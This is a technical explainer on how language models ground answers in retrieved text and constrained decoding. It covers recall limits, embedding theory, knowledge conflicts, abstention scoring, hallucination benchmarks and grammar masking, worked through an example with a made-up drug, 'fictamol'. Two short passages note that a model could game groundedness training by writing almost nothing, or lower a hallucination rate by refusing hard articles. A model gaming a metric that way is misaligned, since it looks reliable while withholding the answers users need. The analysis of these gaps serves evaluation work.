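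Suppose each question needs one passage, the retriever finds it 90% of the time, and the model then uses it correctly 95% of the time. The model will answer at most 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of questions correctly using the passage. It may get a few more right from memory or by guessing, but those answers won't be based on the documents. If a question needs two passages and the retriever finds each independently 90% of the time, it finds both only 81% of the time. If the model still uses them correctly 95% of the time, about 77% of answers are right.

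Average recall can also be high when a retriever misses every passage of one kind. If a tenth of the needed passages are exceptions for particular patients and the rest are general rules, a retriever that finds every rule but no exceptions still has a recall of 90%.

### Search in several rounds

A model can search several times, using the results of one query to write the next. FACTS Search, which Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025, tests this with 1,884 questions and gives every model the same web search tool. One question asks in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency granted a special status to the drug with DrugBank ID DB11978. The model has to find the drug's name before it can look for the date.

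Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the 15 models, 83.8%, with an average of 3.39 searches per question. GPT-5 reached 77.7% with 4.28 searches. Grok 4 Fast searched the most, 4.74 times on average, but got 67.3% right, so more searching did not by itself improve accuracy. Claude 4.5 Sonnet left 22.2% of the questions unanswered but got 89.7% of the rest right, the highest rate of any model.

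Searching in several rounds lets a model try other words when a search fails, but it takes time. Yang and colleagues argue that one well-designed query can do better. In their system, a language model predicts which terms the right document would contain. The software then discards terms that are missing from the index or too common to be useful, and runs a single BM25 search. They tested it on 232 hard questions with a collection of 25.6 million Wikipedia documents. Recall was 9.7% for the top result, 15.3% for the top 10 and 36.1% for the top 100, higher than for agents that could search for up to 100 rounds. The top 100 results still missed nearly two thirds of the needed documents.

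### Negation and old editions

Search sometimes fails because a passage can be similar to the query without being relevant. Suppose a nurse asks for painkillers that don't cause drowsiness. BM25 ranks passages higher if they contain "drowsiness", but most of those passages warn about it. Yang and colleagues note that vector search also offers little control over what to exclude. A keyword search can exclude every passage containing the word, but this would also remove passages saying that a drug "does not cause drowsiness".

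Old editions are a problem because neither BM25 nor the dot product uses dates. If last year's fictamol entry differs from this year's only in the dose, BM25 gives both the same score for the question "What is the maximum dose of fictamol?" The hospital therefore has to remove old editions from the index or filter by date before the search. A later section covers malicious documents.

### The limits of a single vector

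Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that a vector of fixed length can't serve every possible combination of documents. Suppose that for every set of $k$ documents out of $n$, some question should return exactly that set, with each right document scoring at least $2\gamma$ above each wrong one. Then the number of dimensions $d$, meaning the number of entries in each vector, must satisfy

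$$d\geq\frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of such sets. The proof shows that the question vectors for any two sets must be at least $2\gamma$ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit in $d$ dimensions.

With $\gamma$ at 0.1, embeddings need at least 8 dimensions to retrieve every possible pair from 10,000 passages, and at least 52 to retrieve every set of ten from a million. DPR has 768. Weller and colleagues also list much higher figures, such as 425 dimensions for sets of 100 from a million, but no number of dimensions is enough in that case. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that the largest possible gap between right and wrong documents is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ for sets of $k$, which is 0.1 for sets of 100, and the required gap is 0.2. They also proved that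 $k\ln(n/k)$ dimensions, up to a constant factor, are necessary and sufficient for the best achievable gap, so the requirement grows slowly as the collection size $n$ increases.

Real models fail long before they reach these limits. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short descriptions of people's likes, with questions such as "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?" that each have two right documents. Single-vector models struggled to reach 20% recall even in their top 100 results, while BM25 was nearly perfect. When the researchers replaced words with synonyms in a 46-document version, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while one vector model's fell by 38.9%. They found that 12 dimensions are enough for this small version if the vectors are fitted directly to the answers, so dimension alone can't explain the failures.

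Wikum, Mishra and colleagues investigated the cause on 20 datasets in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026). They kept the document vectors fixed and calculated, for each question, a vector that ranked the right documents as high as possible. Recall with these vectors exceeded 95% on nearly all the datasets, but it rarely exceeded 50% with the question vectors that real models produced. On BRIGHT, a test that requires reasoning, further training brought one model's recall to 98% on the training questions but only 25% on new ones. The main difficulty seems to be turning an unfamiliar question into the right vector. Simple factual questions are easier, as DPR's results show.

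One alternative is to keep several vectors per text, so that individual words can match. A model of this kind reached 99.8% on new LIMIT questions after training. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) proved that for some collections, single vectors must be exponentially large to rank the documents correctly, while sets of vectors can stay much smaller.

### Whether the text is sufficient

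A retriever can return relevant passages that still don't answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer, and insufficient if it is incomplete or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. A sufficient context can still contain false information.

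Joren and colleagues had people label 115 pairs of questions and contexts by whether the context was sufficient to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one example, agreed with the labels 93% of the time. Checking only whether the text contained the reference answer agreed 81% of the time, which suggests that measures like the one in the table above are only a rough guide. The researchers then used Gemini to judge contexts from MuSiQue, a test whose questions require two to four linked facts. Although each question came with 20 text snippets, 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient. Raising the limit on context length from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens made almost no difference. Models often answer even when the context is insufficient, as the next section describes.

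Suppose a nurse asks for the maximum dose of fictamol without mentioning that the patient has kidney disease. The retriever returns the 40 mg passage and misses the kidney passage. The returned passage would probably pass a check for sufficient context, because it fully answers the question as worded and nothing in it points to an exception. If the nurse mentions kidney disease, the check is more likely to detect that the passage doesn't cover it.

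The hospital can reduce this risk by having the software fetch the whole entry for a drug whenever any passage from it ranks high enough. The retriever then needs to find only one of the two passages. If it finds each independently 90% of the time, it finds at least one 99% of the time and both 81% of the time. The prompt gets longer, and the method fails if the handbook puts the kidney rule in a separate chapter on kidney disease. In that case, the software needs a second search for exceptions, even when the nurse doesn't ask about them.

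## Generating an answer from supplied text

Retrieved passages change a model's answer without changing its weights. The model computes the logits for each new token from all the text before it, so adding passages to the prompt changes those logits.

Suppose a nurse asks for the maximum daily dose of fictamol for a patient with kidney disease. The model's training text included the usual limit of 40 mg but not the 20 mg limit for kidney disease, which is in a handbook. This example treats each dose as one token and ignores all others. Without the handbook passage in the prompt, "40 mg" has a logit of 2.0 and "20 mg" has a logit of 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of 88% and 12%. With the passage, the logits are 2.2 and 2.0, and the probabilities are 55% and 45%. A decoder that always takes the most probable token therefore still gives the wrong dose.

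### When the passage contradicts the weights

A knowledge conflict occurs when the supplied text contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han et al., 2023) gives an example with LLaMA, an early open-weight model. A document in the prompt listed Argentina's football World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, the model still answered "Two", partly because its training data was out of date.

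NQ-Swap tests how models handle such conflicts. It uses questions from Natural Questions, each paired with a document in which the correct answer has been replaced with a random name. A model passes if it gives the false replacement, so the test measures groundedness but not factuality. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA passed 9.6% of the time. It scored only 23.8% with the original documents, so conflict was not its only problem. FLAN-T5, which was further trained to follow instructions, scored 85.5% with the original documents and 73.0% with the altered ones.

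Shi and colleagues found that, in all three model families without instruction training, the larger model they tested did worse on the altered documents than the smaller one. They suggest that larger models may rely more on what they learned in training.

Exceptions to general rules are a likely source of conflict between a model's training and the retrieved text. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hallucination-Free?* that a model may have seen far more text about a broad legal rule than about a special case, and may follow its training even when the retrieved text covers the special case. The kidney limit for fictamol is a similar exception.

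### Context-aware decoding

Shi and colleagues proposed a method called context-aware decoding, which changes how the decoder scores tokens and requires no training. The software runs the model twice for each token, once with the context $c$ and once without it. It then favours tokens that the context made more likely:

$$\tilde p(w)\propto p(w\mid c,x)\left(\frac{p(w\mid c,x)}{p(w\mid x)}\right)^{a}$$

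Here $x$ is the question and the answer so far, and $a$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If $a$ is zero, the result is ordinary decoding. Writing $u_c(w)$ for a token's logit with the context and $u_0(w)$ for its logit without it, the same rule is a softmax over the scores

$$(1+a)\,u_c(w)-a\,u_0(w)$$

For the patient with kidney disease and $a=1$, the scores are

$$\text{20 mg:}\quad 2\times2.0-0=4.0$$

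$$\text{40 mg:}\quad 2\times2.2-2.0=2.4$$

The preferred answer changes from 40 mg to 20 mg, which now has a probability of about 83%. Any value of $a$ above about 0.11 would reverse the order.

The table shows the percentage of exact matches in the tests by Shi and colleagues, who set $a$ to 1.

| Model | Original documents, ordinary | Original documents, context-aware | Altered documents, ordinary | Altered documents, context-aware |
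|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 20B | 22.8 | 32.1 | 16.1 | 36.8 |
| LLaMA 13B | 22.3 | 33.6 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| LLaMA 30B | 23.8 | 34.0 | 9.6 | 37.7 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 85.5 | 82.5 | 73.0 | 77.1 |

The method nearly quadrupled LLaMA 30B's score on altered documents, but the model still gave the document's answer less than 40% of the time. The method slightly lowered FLAN-T5's score on the original documents, which Shi and colleagues attribute to that model's earlier training on the same questions.

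Another possible reason is that the formula penalizes every token the model already favoured, including correct ones. Suppose the next patient has healthy kidneys and the prompt contains the whole fictamol entry, which mentions both doses. "40 mg" has a logit of 3.0 with the entry and 2.5 without it. "20 mg" has a logit of 1.5 with the entry and −1.0 without it, because the entry introduced that number. Ordinary decoding correctly picks 40 mg. Context-aware decoding with $a=1$ gives 40 mg a score of 3.5 and 20 mg a score of 4.0, so it picks the wrong dose. The results for the other three models in the table fit this explanation, since with the adjustment they did better on false documents than on true ones.

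*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) aims to avoid making answers worse where the context doesn't help, and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) proposes another variant, factorized contrastive decoding. Like other methods that alter token scores, both need access to the model's logits.

### Training for groundedness

Developers can also train a model to rely on its context. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, note that pretraining rewards a model for predicting plausible text, not for staying within a document. Later training can correct this in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples, such as a question with passages and an answer that uses only those passages. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Jacovi and colleagues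 cite Roit and others, who trained a summarizer this way using feedback on whether the source text entailed the summary.

FLAN-T5 outperformed LLaMA on altered documents, which suggests that training can matter more than the decoding rule, although the two models also differ in other ways. However, Jacovi and colleagues warn that training can reduce creativity and novelty, which developers try to improve at the same stage.

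If training penalizes only unsupported claims, a model can score well by writing very little. For example, if a nurse asks for a dose, the answer "Follow the handbook's advice on dosing" contains no unsupported claim but doesn't give the dose.

### The price of abstention

If the supplied text doesn't contain the answer, the model should say so. Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did well when the text was sufficient, but often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when it wasn't.

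To teach abstention, developers can include training questions whose passages lack the answer, paired with a reply such as "The handbook does not say". In reinforcement learning, the scoring rule sets how sure the model should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p-c(1-p)$ on average, which is above zero only if

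$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, as in the AA-Omniscience test, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%, and if the penalty is nine points, the threshold is 90%. A higher threshold prevents wrong answers but also suppresses some right ones.

Cheng and colleagues report how often models abstained in two of their tests. One tests factual recall and uses only questions that five open-weight models had all failed. The other is FACTS Search, described in the previous section. The table shows percentages of all questions, with wrong answers calculated as the remainder.

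| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | o3 | 57.0 | 41.1 | 1.9 |
| Memory | GPT-5 | 55.7 | 31.0 | 13.3 |
| Memory | Grok 4 Fast | 15.7 | 69.9 | 14.4 |
| Memory | GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 16.4 | 67.6 |
| Search | Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| Search | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 69.8 | 8.0 | 22.2 |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast answered about the same number of questions correctly, but Grok 4 Fast was wrong four times as often. A model can therefore abstain without losing many correct answers, if it abstains mainly on questions it would get wrong. Abstaining seems to have lost more correct answers in the search test, where Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave 3.8 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than Gemini 3 Pro, but also 14 fewer right ones. Under the scoring rule above, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 3.7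 times the credit for a right one. A penalty that large could easily be appropriate for questions about drug doses, but probably not for questions about visiting hours.

More recent models are often good at noticing that a document lacks a particular figure. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, August 2026) reports results on 204 questions that test whether models invent a figure that isn't in the target document. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its result may not be comparable. A model that declined every question would presumably also score 100%, so these scores don't show how many answerable questions the models would decline.

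### FACTS Grounding

Models also add unsupported claims even when the document contains the answer. The FACTS Grounding test measures how often this happens in long answers. People wrote its 1,719 prompts, each containing a document, a request and an instruction to use only that document. The documents average 2,500 tokens, run up to 32,000, and cover subjects including medicine, law and finance. Jacovi and colleagues left out requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, so a nurse's question could well be harder than those in the test. They published 860 prompts and kept 859 private. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the data science platform Kaggle holds the private prompts and runs the tests.

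In the first version, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged each answer. A judge failed any answer that contained an unsupported claim, and a model's score was the average of its pass rates from the three judges. An answer also failed if all three judges agreed that it didn't address the request. This rule lowered the models' scores by 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points.

The best of the nine models, Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, scored 83.6%, so it failed about one prompt in six. OpenAI's o1-preview scored lowest, at 61.7%.

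Version 2, from December 2025, uses the same prompts but has two new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with revised instructions. Cheng and colleagues report mostly lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1%, GPT-5.1 50.0% and o4 mini 29.3%. The change of judges probably explains much of the drop, because Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 85.3% on the first version, according to LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*. By March 2026 the top score had risen only slightly, to 76.2% for GPT-5.2, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest.

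Groundedness doesn't necessarily improve along with other abilities. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on recalling facts from memory and 20 points higher on searching for them, but 5 points lower on grounding.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs another widely used comparison, in which models summarize articles. In late 2025, Vectara replaced the original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 new ones. The new articles are up to 32,000 tokens long, and about half are difficult texts such as technical manuals. Vectara prompts the models to use only the passage, not to infer anything, and to keep the summary below 20% of the original length.

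Vectara's detection model gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Several models built to reason at length before answering did much worse: Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were above 10%. Vectara does not explain the difference, but reasoning models may draw conclusions more often, which the prompt forbids even when the conclusions are correct. Rates were also higher for long and complex articles.

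Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate, so a model could lower its rate by refusing to summarize the hardest articles. Vectara also publishes each model's answer rate, and its list of the top 25 includes only models that summarized at least 95% of the articles.

Vectara has a commercial interest in these results, since high rates help sell its products, which include the detector that produces the rates. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, its researchers cite the limitations of detectors as the reason for a second leaderboard, which uses a language model guided by human-labelled examples as the judge. A later section covers how reliable such judges are.

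### Legal research products

The tests above give the model a document, but a product also has to find the right one. Magesh and colleagues tested three legal research tools that find documents and generate answers from them. Their study appeared in April 2025, after a 2024 preprint. At the time, an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

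Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't choose questions based on the results. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on the time or jurisdiction, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers read every answer and checked its citations by hand.

In a test of AI legal research tools, an answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. GPT-4 without any documents hallucinated on 43%. Westlaw's tool appears to use GPT-4, so retrieval may have removed only about a quarter of that model's hallucinations.

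A third tool, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated on just over 17% of the questions, according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, about the same rate as Lexis+ AI. However, over 60% of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were incomplete, meaning that it declined to answer, missed the question or gave no citation. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, which leaves about 18% incomplete. Of the complete answers, more than 40% of Ask Practical Law AI's and about 21% of Lexis+ AI's contained hallucinations.

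Some of the errors were failures of groundedness, such as when Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. Lexis+ AI made a different kind of error when it described the legal standard for abortion restrictions using a real decision that relied on *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. That answer matched its source, so it was grounded in the sense used here, but Magesh and colleagues count it as a hallucination because it was wrong about current law.

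These figures describe products from 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the companies appear to have updated the tools since then.

### Why the rates differ

GPT-5 passed 69.6% of the FACTS Grounding prompts, and more than 10% of its summaries failed Vectara's test, but the University of Hong Kong (HKU) gave it 100 out of 100 for faithfulness. Every faithfulness score in HKU's ranking is a multiple of four, which suggests a test of about 25 items. On a test that small, a model that fails one time in ten could get a perfect score by luck.

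Answer length also has a large effect when a single unsupported claim fails the whole answer. If each claim has a probability $q$ of being unsupported, independently of the others, an answer with $n$ claims passes with probability

$$(1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is 1.5%, an answer with 5 claims fails about 7% of the time, and one with 20 claims fails about 26% of the time. A model that writes short summaries can therefore have a much lower failure rate than one that writes long reports, even if their individual claims are equally reliable.

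Judges also disagree with each other. On the public prompts in the first version of FACTS Grounding, before applying the rule about evasive answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 69.2% of o1-preview's answers and GPT-4o passed 50.1% of the same answers. Jacovi and colleagues also found that judges rated their own answers about 3% higher than those of other models.

The tests also treat abstention differently. Suppose the hospital's assistant receives 100 requests that the handbook can answer. It declines 20, makes unsupported claims in 8 and answers 72 well. Vectara's method would exclude the 20 refusals and give a hallucination rate of 8 in 80, or 10%. FACTS Grounding would probably count both the refusals and the unsupported answers as failures and give a score of 72%. Magesh and colleagues would report 8% of responses as hallucinated and 20% as incomplete.

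## Restricting which words the model can produce

A constrained decoder can block a wrong dose outright, whereas retrieval and training can make it unlikely. The difficulty is working out which tokens to block at each step.

### The masking loop

Suppose the hospital's software expects each reply as a record in JSON, a common text format for data, such as `{"drug": "fictamol", "dose_mg": 40}`. Early methods forced particular words into a text, but this rule covers the form of the whole output. It defines a set $L$ of valid outputs. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, define the allowed tokens after a text $u$ as those that leave at least one valid way to finish:

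$$A(u)=\{v:\ uvw\in L\ \text{for some text } w\}$$

At each step, the decoder finds $A(u)$ for the text so far, blocks all other tokens and picks one of those that remain. The set of blocked tokens is called a mask.

The decoder allows the token that ends the output only if $u$ is already valid, so every finished output is valid. An unfinished output may be invalid; for example, if the software stops the model at a length limit, the record may lack its closing bracket.

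### Regular expressions and state machines

A regular expression is a compact pattern for text. For example, `[0-9]+ mg` matches one or more digits followed by " mg". Software can turn such a pattern into a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads characters. The machine for the dose pattern moves to a second state after the first digit and stays there for further digits. It then passes through one state for each character of " mg". The decoder only has to store the current state, not the whole text.

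*Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) illustrates this with a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the decoder blocks only "A". If it picks ".2", the number already has its decimal point, so the decoder allows only "42" and "1" next.

Real vocabularies have 100,000 tokens or more, and testing every token at every step is slow. Willard and Louf test them all in advance and store a list of allowed tokens for each state. During generation, the decoder only looks up the list for its current state, which on average takes the same time regardless of vocabulary size. Their open-source library, Outlines, works this way.

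### Grammars and stack machines

JSON allows lists inside lists, to any depth. A finite-state machine can't track unlimited nesting, because it has a fixed number of states. Formats like this need a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can refer to each other and to themselves. One rule might define a list as an opening bracket, some items and a closing bracket, and another might define an item as a number or a list.

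A pushdown automaton, which is a state machine with a stack, can follow such a grammar. It can add or remove items only at the top of the stack. When it enters an inner rule, it adds the position where it should resume in the outer rule, and when it finishes the inner rule, it removes that position and resumes there. After `[[40, 20`, the stack holds the position in the outer list. The first closing bracket ends the inner list, the second ends the outer one, and the decoder blocks a third.

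The stack can grow without limit, so no table can list the allowed tokens for every possible stack. Token boundaries also don't always match the boundaries in the grammar. Willard and Louf split the Python function `def foo(): pass` into the tokens "d", "ef", " f", "oo(", "):", " " and "pass". The token "oo(" both completes the function's name and opens its list of inputs, so the decoder has to follow two grammar rules to check one token. Some tokens contain only part of a character.

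### Faster masks

Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) found in *XGrammar* that the top of the stack alone determines whether most tokens are allowed. Their library tests these tokens in advance. It checks the rest of the stack only for tokens that run past the end of the current rule, such as a double closing bracket. With a JSON grammar and the Llama 3.1 model, 1,134 of about 128,000 tokens required this check. They reduced that number to 120 by also working out in advance what text can follow each rule.

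This preparation takes time, which is a problem if the grammar arrives only with the user's request, as *XGrammar-2* (2026) notes. Another library, llguidance, starts in about 2 milliseconds, according to its developer, Guidance AI. The library stores the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same first bytes share a branch, so one wrong byte rules out every token on that branch.

The PSC method, from Li, Dong and colleagues' *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), does more of the computation in advance. It builds a single machine that reads the stack once and returns all the allowed tokens. The table shows the average time, in microseconds, to compute a mask for one token with the Llama 3 vocabulary.

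| Method | Java | SQL | JSON with a fixed set of fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 309,514 | 324,664 | 26,258 |
| llguidance | 1,352 | 826 | 73 |
| PSC | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

At XGrammar's speed for Java, computing the masks for a 500-token program would take more than two and a half minutes. A few very slow cases may raise such averages, as Guidance AI says of its own comparison. PSC takes about 28 seconds to prepare for each JSON format and 78 minutes for SQL, a language for querying databases. The 28 seconds would matter little to a hospital that uses the same record format all day.

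### Soundness and completeness

The guarantee depends on the program that decides which partial outputs to accept. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this program sound if every partial output it accepts can still lead to a valid output, and complete if it accepts every partial output that can lead to one. An unsound program lets the decoder run into dead ends, and an incomplete one blocks valid outputs. A decoder with an unsound program can still guarantee valid outputs if it checks each finished output and discards failures.

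Even a sound and complete program enforces only the rule someone wrote. The pattern `[0-9]+ mg` blocks "2.5 mg", which may be the right dose of another drug. Nagy and colleagues saw a similar effect when they had three models write TypeScript programs using a grammar that covered only part of the language. The grammar reduced the number of programs that compiled from 781 of 1,080 to 651. Libraries also differ in which features of a format they support. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) compares six libraries and measures declared coverage separately from coverage in practice.

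A grammar can also be too loose. One model, restricted to a grammar for a small programming language, wrote "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program using explicit variable", which the grammar accepted as a series of function calls.

Nagy and colleagues' tool, ChopChop, can enforce rules about what a program means. For each token the model might add next, it takes all the programs that the output could still become, removes those that break the rule, and blocks the token if none are left. Suppose the rule allows only sums of odd numbers with an even total, and the text so far is "1+2". ChopChop blocks a plus sign, because it would leave the even number 2 in the sum. It allows another "2", because the text could become "1+221".

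In one test, the models had to rewrite short programs without changing what they compute. They succeeded in 118 of 150 attempts with ChopChop, but in none without constraints or with only a grammar. Many failures came from text around the code. When the prompt asked the models to mark where the code began and ended, successes rose to 124 with ChopChop, 39 with only a grammar and 26 without constraints. In the TypeScript test, more programs compiled with ChopChop (932), but a program that compiles may still do the wrong thing.

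Constraints can also block the most likely continuation because of earlier text that the model can no longer revise. For example, a model may declare a value as constant and then need to change it 10 lines later. Nagy and colleagues report that models usually didn't recover from such conflicts. At best, they wrote blank lines or comments.

### How masking distorts probabilities

A mask takes into account whether a valid ending exists, but not how likely the model is to write it. Suppose the reply must consist of a single dose, and the patient has kidney disease. The model starts with "40" 90% of the time and with "20" 10% of the time. After "40", it nearly always goes on to write "mg, reduced to 20 mg in kidney disease", so the probability of a valid ending is only 0.01. After "20", the probability is 0.9. Without a mask, the two valid replies have these probabilities:

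$$p(\text{40 mg})=0.9\times0.01=0.009$$

$$p(\text{20 mg})=0.1\times0.9=0.09$$

Among valid replies, "40 mg" should therefore appear about 9% of the time (0.009/0.099). But the mask allows both "40" and "20" as a first token, so "40" still has a 90% probability. The mask then blocks the rest of the sentence, including the exception that made the answer correct, and leaves only "40 mg", which is dangerous.

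Alpay and Senturk give the exact correction. Let $h(u)$ be the probability that the model, left alone, would finish the text $u$ validly. The right probability for the next token $v$ is

$$p(v\mid u,\text{valid})=p(v\mid u)\,\frac{h(uv)}{h(u)}$$

Masking gives the same result only if $h(uv)$ is equal for all allowed tokens. Here it is 0.01 for one and 0.9 for the other.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, describe the distortion by the feasible mass $\alpha_t$, the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$. Under masking, a valid output $z$ has probability

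$$q(z)=\frac{p(z)}{\prod_t \alpha_t}$$

If the ending counts as one step, this gives 0.009/0.01 = 0.9 for "40 mg" and 0.09/0.9 = 0.1 for "20 mg". Masking inflates an output's probability more when the model assigns a lower probability to a valid ending.

### Ways to reduce the distortion

One remedy is to generate several masked outputs and weight each by the product of its feasible masses. In the example, ten replies would include, on average, nine that say "40 mg", each with a weight of 0.01, and one that says "20 mg", with a weight of 0.9. The weighted share of "40 mg" is then 0.09/0.99, which is the correct 9%. A related method, grammar-aligned decoding, estimates during generation how likely each allowed token is to lead to a valid ending.

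*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) tested the weighting method with ten samples from a 1-billion-parameter model, combining the weights with a score for how well the model could reconstruct the input from the output. Performance rose from 43.4 to 51.1 out of 100 for finding names in text, but fell from 33.9 to 30.2 for translating English into glosses, the written labels for signs in a sign language. The method also requires about ten times as much generation, so on this evidence it isn't a dependable fix.

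Reddy and colleagues have the model write an unconstrained draft first, then write the final output under the mask with the draft in its context. The draft makes the required format more likely, so the mask removes less probability. Across six models and four tests of mathematics and logic, average accuracy rose from 32.9% with ordinary masking to 43.5%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the smallest model improved from 15.2% to 39.0% and the largest, with 14 billion parameters, from 86.4% to 95.2%.

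Tuccio and colleagues instead train the model with reinforcement learning, without labelled answers. The model writes several valid outputs for each input, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them. An output scores higher if it is likely given the input, and if the input is likely given the output. The second criterion discourages generic outputs that would fit almost any input. Training raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over ordinary masking on three tasks, with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

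The trained model needs no extra computation when it answers, but a new grammar requires new training. Using beam search to look for the most probable valid output sometimes works better than training. On the name-finding test, the original 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.7 with beam search, while the trained model scored 78.7 without beam search.

### Whether format rules harm reasoning

Reddy and colleagues cite three studies in which strict formats lowered performance by 10–30%. To find the cause, they compared a plain prompt, a prompt that describes the format, and the same format-describing prompt with masking, on the MATH500 mathematics test. Describing the format lowered the six models' scores by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points, and masking lowered them by a further 9 to 28 points. The largest model scored 76.0% with the plain prompt, 70.8% with the format described and 47.6% with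 masking.

They attribute the drop to distorted probabilities, but it is at least as plausible that the mask may have done most of its harm by leaving the model no room for working. In their example, the model has to solve $3(2x-1)=81$ in a format that has room only for a final answer. With masking, it answers 27, which is the value of $2x-1$, an intermediate step. With a draft, which gives it room for working, it correctly answers 14. Testing a format with a field for working before the answer would help to separate the two effects.

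Li and colleagues found that constraints helped three small models turn instructions into JSON records. They counted a record as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. Enforcing the required fields raised accuracy from 55.6% to 68.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, from 64.7% to 67.7% for Qwen2.5 0.5B and from 28.3% to 56.6% for Gemma 3 270M. These tasks need little reasoning, and small models often get the format wrong.

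Masking also helped in one of the experiments by Reddy and colleagues. Models translating English into logical formulas scored at most 1% with prompts alone and 15–23% with masking. Masking seems to help when the format is the hard part of the task, and to harm when the model needs to work through a problem and the format leaves no room for it. The models in both studies had at most 14 billion parameters, so the effects on the largest current models may differ.

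A developer can often avoid the conflict by constraining only the answer. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (Štulc and Drchal, 2026) lets models reason freely and applies the mask only after the marker that ends the reasoning. If a model never writes that marker, it produces no answer.

### Rules built from documents and databases

The set of allowed outputs can also come from external content, which makes the constraint a form of grounding. The simplest case is a list of names. Suppose the handbook contains fictamol and another made-up drug, fictazine. A prefix tree stores both names under the branch "fict", which splits into "amol" and "azine". After "fict", the decoder allows only those two endings, so the output can't name a third drug. Štulc and Drchal cite GENRE, a 2021 system that generated names this way.

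A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things. A link labeled "usual maximum dose" might connect the drug fictamol to 40 mg, and another labeled "maximum dose in kidney disease" might connect it to 20 mg. A decoder can restrict the model to paths that exist in the graph, so that it writes the drug, then one of the drug's links, then the value at the end of that link. The model can't combine "maximum dose in kidney disease" with 40 mg, because the graph contains no such path.

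For a database, the rule can combine the grammar of SQL with the names of the tables and columns, so the model can't query a column that doesn't exist. Li and colleagues found that a general SQL grammar, which lacks these names, raised Llama 3.2 1B's share of correct queries only from 23.1% to 24.9%.

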